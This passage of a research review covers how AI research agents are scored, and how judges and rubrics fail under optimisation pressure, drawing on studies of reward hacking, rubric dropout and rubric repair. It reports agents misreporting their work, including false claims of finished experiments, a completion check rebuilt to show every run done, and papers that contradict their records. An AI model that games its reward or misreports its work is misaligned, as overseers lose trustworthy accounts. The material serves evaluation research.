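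Some systematic errors affect a whole group of judges. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), language models and human scientists rated the same research ideas. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, but the models gave almost every idea an acceptable mark. Averaging more marks from such judges would not correct this leniency. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

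Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The overlap between two AI reviewers was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% between two human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a second human, though it doesn't measure shared error, because some of the shared criticisms were surely correct.

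Judges can also favour their own work. Brueckner and colleagues used three judges, two of which were models that also took part in the benchmark. They removed the models' names from the runs, but each model's writing style remained. GPT-5.6-sol rated its own runs 0.83 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the other judges' marks. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was only 0.42 points, and both other judges put Opus 5 first.

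### How training exploits a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from its judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. One judge provided the reward during training, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, later marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

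Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected:

exploitation rate = (sum of w × N × J) / (sum of w × N)

Here w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three reference judges say that the answer does not meet the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the model gains credit for criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the reference judges unanimously reject those with weights of 3 and 1, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The measure is conservative because it does not count a credit that only two of the three reference judges reject.

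| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited weight was for criteria the answers did not meet, according to all three reference judges. Larger models had the same problem. In medicine, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

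A high exploitation rate alone does not prove exploitation, because the judge's random errors also produce false new credits. Suppose an answer meets 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria and never changes, while the judge errs at random on 10% of its decisions. Between two checks, about 6.3 unmet criteria and 2.7 met ones would gain credit, so 70% of the new credits would be false. Just as many criteria would lose credit, so the total score would stay level.

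In the experiment, the weak judge's score rose sharply while the reference score levelled off, which random error cannot explain. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end.

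Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability of it writing those answers with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, close to the peak in the reference score, while the weak judge's own score kept rising.

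### Errors that recur

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to help sort the 53,447 false credits from the four training runs. The table's criteria are simplified from Wang and colleagues' rubrics, and its faulty answers are invented.

| Error | Share | What the criterion requires | An answer the judge might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Explains that a flat polymer backbone helps charge move along chains and between them | Explains only movement along chains |
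| Counting implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that forming a stable conjugated system drives the reaction | States that the product is conjugated, but not that this drives the reaction |
| Matching the topic too loosely | 29.4% | Derives the exact condition for waves in a plasma to become unstable | Discusses plasma instability in general |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. The mix also changed little during training or between medicine and science. This suggests that the errors come more from the task of matching text to criteria than from one model's peculiarities.

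Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent judging errors. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to reject a criterion if the answer missed any part of it, yet the most common error was accepting a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it. Splitting such a criterion into separate items would make each decision easier, but an answer could then earn marks for one part without the other, unless the rule for combining the items requires both.

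A judge that matches loosely could also give the tidy agent in the running example 0.25 for accuracy, which is enough to rank the agent's report first even under a geometric mean.

### Why agreement on ordinary work is not enough

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all their judges with medical and science experts on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures and equals 100 for perfect agreement. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. The two judges differed by only 4 to 6 points on these ordinary answers, but very widely in how much they were exploited during training.

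A small share of errors can matter a lot because training changes which answers the judge grades. Suppose a judge passes every bad answer that has a certain feature and grades all other answers correctly. If 1% of answers before training are bad and have the feature, the judge agrees with experts 99% of the time. If training then rewards the feature until 60% of answers are of this kind, agreement falls to 40%, although the judge has not changed.

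The same caution applies to the reference judges. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against the experts, about the same as the strong training judge. No experts marked the trained models' answers, so if all four judges shared a mistake, the exploitation rate would not include it. Experts would have to mark answers from later in training to find such mistakes.

### Whether polished presentation sways AI reviewers

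AI reviewers of research papers can agree well with human reviewers on ordinary papers but still be misled by papers optimised for high scores. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), all the models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, broadly in line with human reviewers. But when the researchers changed only the presentation, the reviews became more favourable. The AI reviewers described the scientific contributions as stronger, although the science had not changed, and sometimes repeated a paper's own claims about its importance. Papers revised with one model's feedback also received more favourable reviews from other models.

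Experiments on how writing style affects an AI reviewer's scores need two versions of the same paper. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that better papers are often also more polished and confident, so comparing different papers can't show whether the science or the writing earned the higher score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, cites one study in which rewriting without changing the science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Part of such a gain may be fair, because a clearer paper deserves a better mark for clarity, but a higher mark for soundness is an error because the science is the same.

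*When AI reviews science* (2026) found that an AI referee gave lower scores to papers with cautious wording, both strong papers and ones that human reviewers had rejected. Bold wording scored about the same as neutral wording. A judge with this bias could mark down an agent for stating its uncertainty, even if the rubric has an integrity criterion meant to reward doing so.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that polish has also become less informative. Careful writing and clean figures used to suggest that the author had spent time on the work, but agents now produce them by default, even for hasty studies with thin results.

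### What rerunning the code can settle

A rerun gives the judge much better evidence than the report alone, and it isn't affected by how well the agent writes. It can show that the submitted code works, that it produces the files the agent describes, and that the numbers in the report match those files. It also exposes results that the agent copied in from elsewhere.

Rerunning a mistaken analysis usually repeats the mistake. In *PaperBenchX*, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 both built working simulations of a smartphone with eight antennas. The reruns succeeded and reproduced several secondary measurements, but neither agent reproduced the main result, how well the antennas worked at the intended frequencies. Astra's simulation also defined a critical length but didn't use it in the simulated antenna.

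Zhang and colleagues found that agents tended to check whether their code ran and produced the required files, but not whether the result made scientific sense. If a rubric gives marks for working code, a judge that treats a successful run as proof of a correct result will credit any mistake the agent missed in this way.

A rerun also does not check the input data. If an agent analyses readings from a badly calibrated instrument, the rerun can reproduce the analysis perfectly without revealing the fault. A rerun cannot show which other analyses the agent tried and left out unless the evaluator also has the full log. To find such problems, someone has to compare the result with independent evidence, such as a new measurement, a different method or a case with a known answer.

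## What happens when agents are trained or told to raise the score

A flaw in a score does little harm while nobody is trying to raise it. Optimisation pressure is the effort that a person, a program or the agent itself puts into finding higher-scoring behaviour. This effort tends to expose the cases where the score does not match the target.

### Where the pressure comes from

The simplest way to raise the score is to let an agent make many attempts and keep the one that scores highest. This can select better work when there are few attempts, but mostly worthless work when there are many. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a trick that earns full marks for a worthless report, and no honest attempt earns full marks. With eight attempts, the chance of selecting a worthless report is only 0.8%, so the selected report is nearly always the best of eight honest ones.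 With a thousand attempts, the chance of selecting a worthless report rises to 63%.

Reinforcement learning can go further by making a rare trick common if it earns a high reward. Developers already use it to train scientific agents on process criteria. *SciLENS* (2026) rewards an agent for giving a correct final answer, identifying the question's main constraints in its first steps, and breaking the question into simpler parts. *PaperGym* (2026) trains models to write research plans and scores the plans on innovation, experimental design, completeness, specificity and soundness. The rubric scores only the plan, so no criterion can depend on how the experiment turns out.

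A third way to push an agent toward a higher score is to show it the grading criteria. One version of the prompt in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the planning model its grading rubric, with instructions to address every aspect without mentioning the rubric items. The prompt also forbids the model to praise its own plan or claim to have results, either of which might impress a judge.

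Agents can easily miss requirements they haven't been told about, which is a good reason to disclose the criteria. But disclosure also makes it easier to pass a check without doing the work, so Tsymbalov and colleagues hide the details of their checks. An agent that knew them could run a command to count the missing values in a table, earn the mark for inspecting the data, and then do nothing about the missing values.

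### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) examines when optimising a proxy is completely safe. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward.

Their main result applies to an agent that can follow any policy, including policies that choose between actions at random. For such an agent, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so doesn't rank policies at all. The result also holds when only some policies are available, as long as the agent can start from one of them and change it slightly in any direction.

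The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so a gain in one place can always offset a small loss in another. The invented rubric has the same structure. Let a be the share of an agent's conclusions that are right and p its average mark on the process criteria. The proxy is 0.35a + 0.65p, and suppose the target is a alone. If a falls by 0.1 while p rises by 0.1, the proxy rises by 0.03. Raising the accuracy weight to 0.9 makes this trade-off less favourable but doesn't prevent it, since a fall of 0.01 in a and a rise of 0.1 in p still raise the proxy by 0.001.

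However, this result does not rule out every practical score. People who compare agents usually choose from a short list, and Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set of policies has a non-constant unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one version of this theorem, in which the proxy must rank the policies differently from the true reward. That version holds only if the policies do not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action.

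Suppose three agents have accuracy and process marks of (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.2). Any positive weights rank them correctly. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so a particular rubric may not be safe. If there is a fourth agent with marks of (0, 1), the invented rubric gives it 0.65 and ranks it above the third agent, which gets 0.235.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find a harmful change, or how much harm the change would do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, by comparing the trained agent with a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. An agent whose true quality rises from 50 to 70 and then falls to 65 has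 not hacked its reward by this definition, although its developers should have stopped training earlier.

### Training on an incomplete rubric

The classic measurements of such a rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Using human judgements would have required too many labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They then optimised answers against weaker proxy models, both by choosing the best of many attempts and by reinforcement learning. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance from the starting model, so moving four times as far only doubled the gain, and then it declined.

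People can read and correct a written rubric, so it might seem safer than a learned reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model they had trained with their strong judge. Their three reference judges compared its answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges were the same, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric gave the trained model these marks relative to the original:

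| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Conciseness fell most, so the judges may have preferred the original model partly because they disliked long answers. But they also found the new answers less accurate. In a separate analysis, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the answers contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones, as training went on. A longer answer has more chances to be wrong even if each claim is as reliable as before, and the extra correct claims don't help a patient who acts on a wrong one.

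One possible explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether a statement is true or require the answer to leave something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

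During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content that should be present, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for truth and unwanted content. After weighting, the first change added roughly 13.4 points to the score and the second subtracted 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion about truth and unwanted content, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, and its overall score would still have risen by about 9.

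The model's rising score on HealthBench may partly reflect the same effect, because 76.1% of that benchmark's weight also rewards content for being present. An independent test can fail to reveal a problem if its rubric has the same gap as the training rubric.

The science results were milder. Overall quality fell by 0.31 points when the model was trained with the strong judge and by 1.65 points with the weak judge, so better judging prevented most of the damage. In comparisons judged without a rubric, the model trained with the strong judge still lost to its original more often than not, winning 37.6% of the time.

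Mahmoud and colleagues are cautious about what caused the decline. They show that the model met more of the content criteria while its answers grew longer and less accurate, but they did not train another model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear. They also trained only once in each setting.

### Telling data-science agents to maximise their reward

The data-science agents that Tsymbalov and colleagues tested do work closer to research than those models, which answered questions in text. The agents build predictive models and correct them after feedback, with at most eight actions per run. A serious error, such as training on the answers, sets the reward for that step to zero. As in the tests of different weights, quality means how well the final model predicts hidden data.

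Tsymbalov and colleagues told some agents to maximise the reward, but did not train any on it. They did not tell one group what the process checks were, and they gave another the names of the public criteria. Each group completed 480 runs across eight language models and ten tasks, and every run was paired with an ordinary one on the same task and data. In a stricter test with two of the models, they told the agent to treat the reward as its only goal and deliberately not to solve the task.

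| Instruction | Paired runs | Change in final reward | Change in quality (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward, criteria hidden | 480 | +0.003 | −0.050 (−0.078 to −0.022) |
| Maximise the reward, criteria named | 480 | +0.014 | −0.039 (−0.067 to −0.012) |
| Pursue only the reward, do not solve the task | 120 | −0.027 | −0.083 (−0.137 to −0.029) |

The instruction to maximise the reward lowered average quality by about 5% to 7% relative to ordinary runs, which averaged 0.754. The final reward hardly changed, but the reward that agents earned along the way rose more clearly. When Tsymbalov and colleagues recalculated it with the weights for performance and code swapped, it rose by 0.021 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.033) with hidden criteria and by 0.026 (0.015 to 0.038) with named ones.

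Most of the loss in quality occurred in runs that finished. Their average quality fell from 0.779 to 0.737 with hidden criteria and to 0.751 with named ones. The agents also made slightly fewer calls to the language model, about 7.1 per run instead of 7.6, so they may have stopped improving their models sooner, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the lower quality.

The agents told not to solve the task still reached a quality of 0.664 and committed no serious errors, but they earned less reward than ordinary agents. Their lower reward is a good sign for the design, because it means an agent can't score well while ignoring prediction altogether. It is more troubling that a seemingly harmless instruction to score well made the work worse.

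The reward was also a poor guide to which workflow was best. Among seven workflows, an agent that kept its files between steps but had no prescribed stages earned the highest average reward, 0.647, and had the lowest average quality, 0.527. It often built good models, but 31% of its runs did not end in a valid submission. The best workflow had a quality of 0.754 but a reward of only 0.600.

### Rewarding a microscope for becoming more certain

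A laboratory agent can have the same problem even when its reward uses no written rubric or language model judge. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, used reinforcement learning to train controllers for an electron microscope on stored rather than live measurements. The controller has limited time and can either image part of the specimen or measure a spectrum at a spot it has already imaged. The scientific aim is to predict the spectrum's strength from the structure in the image.

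The natural reward would be a fall in prediction error across the specimen. In a live experiment nobody can calculate that, because the true values at unmeasured spots are unknown. Kalinin therefore rewards the controller when the prediction model becomes less uncertain about a fixed set of 32 images. Early estimates are unreliable, so the reward gives them less weight:

reward = N/(N + N₀) × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

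Here N is the number of spectra measured so far, and N₀ is the number at which the model has typically made half of its possible improvement.

The total reward can differ from the total fall in uncertainty. Suppose N₀ is 20, and uncertainty rises by 0.4 when the controller has 5 spectra. The weight is 0.2, so the reward is −0.08. If uncertainty later falls by 0.4 when the controller has 80 spectra, the weight is 0.8 and the reward is +0.32. The total reward is then 0.24, although the model is as uncertain as it was at the start.

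A model can also become less uncertain without becoming more accurate. Kalinin compared uncertainty and error after each step, using stored measurements that the controller could not see. For two of the three types of prediction model, falls in uncertainty had little relation to falls in error. For the third, a neural network, the relationship was negative, so its uncertainty could fall while its error rose. An experimenter who watched only the reward could then think the model was improving.

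Uncertainty can still help decide where to measure. With one of the models, a random forest, controllers that sought out uncertain spots ended with a lower overall error than controllers that looked for strong signals. The one-step comparison would not measure this longer-term benefit. All the runs used the same specimen, so other materials could give different results.

Kalinin's other reward is harder to inflate. It gives the controller points for each new record in signal strength, so the total depends only on the first and last records, both of which are actual measurements. But a controller that finds the strongest signal may still predict the rest of the specimen badly. The simulation also has no measurement noise, and on a real instrument a reading inflated by noise could count as a record.

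### What rubric training can improve

Training on rubric rewards can also make models more accurate. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained three small models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe from a study's abstract. The answers are fixed, so accuracy can be measured without a judge. Training on a fixed rubric raised accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4% for one model, from 44.2% to 70.0% for another and from 48.0% to 51.6% for the third.

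The rubric's six criteria rewarded the correct decision, accurate use of the evidence and relevance to the question, and penalised unsupported claims, contradictions of the abstract and missing reasons. Fan and Yoon put the known answer into the decision criterion, so the training rewarded correct conclusions directly, which probably explains much of the success. Researchers cannot write such a criterion for a question science has not yet answered.

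A rubric may be the only practical source of reward for a research plan. *PaperGym* takes its general criteria from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* to avoid the bias that a new rubric might introduce. Sharing criteria also makes results easier to compare, but any gap in the shared criteria affects both projects.

Developers who want to keep these benefits can try to make the rubric harder to exploit. One option is to change the formula that combines the criterion scores, which recovered part of the lost quality in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Other options are to keep the formula and either change which criteria count or rewrite them.

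### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. If a rubric has ten criteria and the dropout rate is 50%, the model might earn its reward from criteria 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 at one step and from a different five when the same question comes up again. All 16 answers to a question in a given step are scored on the same criteria, so their scores are comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

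Dropout of criteria is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose two answers each lead the average answer by 0.4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 0.4 and the other because of four criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both leads average 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the lead from one criterion and 0.1 for the lead from four. The model therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that relies on one trick. The trick still raises the score on average, which suggests that dropout can slow the learning of shortcuts but not remove the incentive. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this argument as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

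The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the largest model's scores out of 100. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Stronger judge, peak | Stronger judge, late | Training judge, late |
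|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 68.5 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 87.6 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 86.9 |

Without dropout, the medical model's scores from both judges rose until about step 240. After that, the stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's kept rising. The late answers in science were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the maximum length.

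Dropout improved the late scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The training judge gave almost the same late marks with and without dropout, so a developer who relied on that judge would not have noticed the benefit. But dropout did not stop the decline. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

Stopping training in time would have helped more than dropout, since the peak scores without dropout (31.2 and 67.5) are higher than the late scores with it. But the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop. Occasional checks by a stronger judge can, as long as that judge doesn't make the same mistakes. Dropout is most useful when nobody can check often enough to catch the peak.

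Dropping too many criteria can lower the score. At a drop rate of 60%, the late medical score was half a point lower than with ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. The benefit of dropping criteria also varied with model size. For the smallest medical model, a 30% rate added 1.7 points and a 50% rate added nothing. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

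Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes that reward 50% of the time. Block dropping raised the stronger judge's scores more than independent dropping did, in both subjects and at every model size. Overlap between criteria, which gives a quality too much influence on a ranking, therefore also makes a shortcut more likely to stay rewarded.

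### Revising the rubric during training

Random dropout does not correct a badly worded criterion. Fan and Yoon revise the rubric as the model's mistakes change. One of their criteria is meant to make a medical model ask where a patient lives, because follow-up care differs between regions. If the criterion requires only that the answer "considers the patient's location", a judge may give credit for a remark that guidelines vary, so the revised wording requires the model to ask.

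After each stage of training, their method collects the model's answers and finds which groups of criteria it fails most often. The weight of a criterion is its base weight multiplied by e^τ, where τ is an adjustment for its group:

new τ = old τ + η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

The step size η controls how quickly the weights move. With η = 0.5, a group that fails 20 percentage points more often than average gains about 11% in weight. Limits on the adjustment prevent a desirable extra from outweighing an essential requirement of the same kind. The method also rewrites unclear criteria, but keeps a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on separate answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement has not changed. During training, an answer earns credit for a criterion only if it contains the required content and supports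 it.

On PubMedQA, the three models' accuracy was 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher with this method than with fixed-rubric training. Fan and Yoon also trained a new model from the beginning on the finished rubric, without revising it further. The table compares this approach with the other methods for the 4-billion-parameter models. Scores are out of 100.

| Training | Medical conversations | Dental X-ray questions |
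|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Original rubric, fixed | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Finished rubric, fixed | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubric revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric produced only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains, and did worse than the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the revisions matters, because a rubric suited to the mistakes a model makes late in training may be a poor guide early in training. If so, another laboratory would need the whole sequence of revisions, not just the final rubric, to reproduce the result.

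Other changes to training can bring similar gains. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.28 on the medical conversations without these revisions, slightly above the full method. On PubMedQA, it came within two percentage points of the full method for all three models. Each result comes from one training run, so it is hard to say how much the revisions add beyond a better algorithm.

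### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for weaknesses in a rubric before any training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write an answer that satisfies every criterion but is seriously flawed. In one example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the name of the capital.

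A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious, and another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy reached just 71.7%.

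Three small chat models were then trained on rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style. For the smallest model, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method reached 22.8%. The adjusted results make it less likely that the gains came from longer or more heavily formatted answers, but the paper acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. None of the models ran experiments, and the tests did not check whether quality eventually fell over a long training run.

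RubricArmor would also miss the flaw in the invented rubric, which is that high scores on other criteria can make up for a zero on accuracy. An attack counts only if a bad answer gets full marks, and the tidy but wrong report gets zero for accuracy. To find this flaw, the attacking model would have to look for a bad report that outscores a good one.

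## Whether high scores go with correct and honest science in published tests

In the experiments in the previous section, researchers trained agents on a score or told them to raise it. Researchers have also tested off-the-shelf agents that, as far as has been reported, were not trained on the score used to evaluate them. These tests help show whether high process scores go with correct results before training on the score has weakened any connection between them.

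### Open problems set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research problems with no published answer. Ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories, supplied the problems by proposing follow-up studies to their own papers and listing the conditions each study had to meet. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. They then ran computer experiments with no time limit and wrote a follow-up paper.

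Each paper has to meet three conditions. Integrity means the agent did what it says it did and its numbers match its records. Completeness means the paper, code and logs contain everything the task requires. Sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's standard for success. A judge marks a list of items for each condition. The strict verdict requires every item to pass, and a lenient verdict requires 90%.

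None of the 135 papers met all three conditions under the strict verdict, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing at least 90% of integrity items | Papers passing all integrity items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.7% | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 54% to 67% | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

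An average score would hide much of this. The six weakest agents would get more than half marks for integrity, although every one of their 90 papers failed at least one item. Opus 5.5 would rank above GPT-5.6-sol, although only four of its papers passed every item, compared with six of GPT-5.6-sol's. GPT-5.6-sol's failures were evidently concentrated in fewer papers. With only 15 papers per agent, the difference between four and six could easily be due to chance.

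The gap is wider for the other two conditions. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the items for completeness and sufficiency, yet only one of its papers was complete and none was sufficient. Part of this gap arises because even an agent that passes most items will rarely pass every item on a long list. The papers weren't necessarily worthless, since four of them were sufficient at the 90% threshold.

The integrity failures are harder to excuse by the arithmetic. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. A paper can appear in more than one group. Some mismatches may be small, such as a wrong setting in the text, and the counts do not separate these from serious ones. A false claim of completed work is serious however well the agent did on the other items.

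Although 114 papers failed on integrity, the judge found that only 83 missed the scientists' targets, so at least 31 papers failed on integrity without missing a target. A score for results alone would have given those papers full credit.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. A judge who marked completeness from this log would have given full marks to a study with missing experiments.

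The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the highest-scoring agent. It marked each paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four marks agreed. Repeated marking would not remove any bias the judge has toward work like its own.

### Papers that look better than their records

A reviewer who reads only the paper cannot notice most of these faults. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They had three agents write 39 computer science papers each, 117 in total, and collected two kinds of AI review, both scored out of 10. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool, saw only the paper. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and results. Two of the researchers also inspected every paper and its files.

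| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and results | Papers that did not match their records | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the papers, they scored Claude Code's 0.52 points higher than Codex's and about the same as the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But Claude Code's papers were about six times as likely as Codex's to contain results or settings that did not match the records. When reviewers could also open the files, Claude Code's lead shrank to 0.09 points.

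Honest papers did not always have strong evidence either. Zhang and colleagues judged the experiments too limited in 41% of Codex's papers, compared with 26% of Claude Code's. Codex often presented its work as a pilot study, which kept its claims modest but left its evidence weak. Kimi Code did worst on both honesty and evidence, with experiments that were too limited in 82% of its papers.

Opening the files may not explain the whole fall in scores, because the second set of reviews also used different reviewers and instructions. A cleaner test would have the same reviewer mark each paper with and without the files. Comparing the papers with their records gives stronger evidence, because people did the comparing and a number either matches the results file or doesn't.

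The paper-only reviewer also did poorly at separating good human-written papers from weaker ones. On 200 ICLR submissions, it gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points, though this comparison favours the humans because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. Even so, 0.25 is small compared with the standard deviation of the paper-only reviewer's scores, which is about 0.7.

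AI reviewers can disagree about how checkable a paper is. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon gave five agent-written papers an average of 4.3 out of 5 for verifiability, and Muse Wonder gave the same papers 2.8. A third AI reviewer, which had access to the agent's records, had given earlier drafts 5.0. Access to records therefore doesn't always lower a score, although this reviewer was a different model and read different drafts.

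### Experiments that run and results that are wrong

Agents are now good at getting scientific software to run, so a criterion that checks only for this is a poor measure of the result. In *PaperBenchX*, ten agents each attempted 93 tasks that involved reproducing published experiments. The rubric's modelling items check the scientific model and its settings, its execution items check that the simulation ran properly, and its validation items check that the results support the published claim. The average marks were 62.7% for modelling, 61.8% for execution and 42.9% for validation.

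Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent without a working simulation has nothing to validate. But even in the 304 of 930 attempts where the agent scored at least 80% for both modelling and execution, the average validation mark was only 58.4%. Only 53 of these 304 attempts (17%) scored above 90% overall, the benchmark's threshold for a full reproduction. In one task, on a device that guides light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution and 41.9% for validation.

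Average scores are also a poor guide to how many experiments an agent can fully reproduce. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 59.1%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 experiments. GLM-5.3 had a lower average than Qwen3.8-Max (40.8% versus 46.8%) but fully reproduced more experiments (seven versus five). These numbers are too small to show that GLM-5.3 is the better choice, but the ranking can depend on whether partial progress earns credit.

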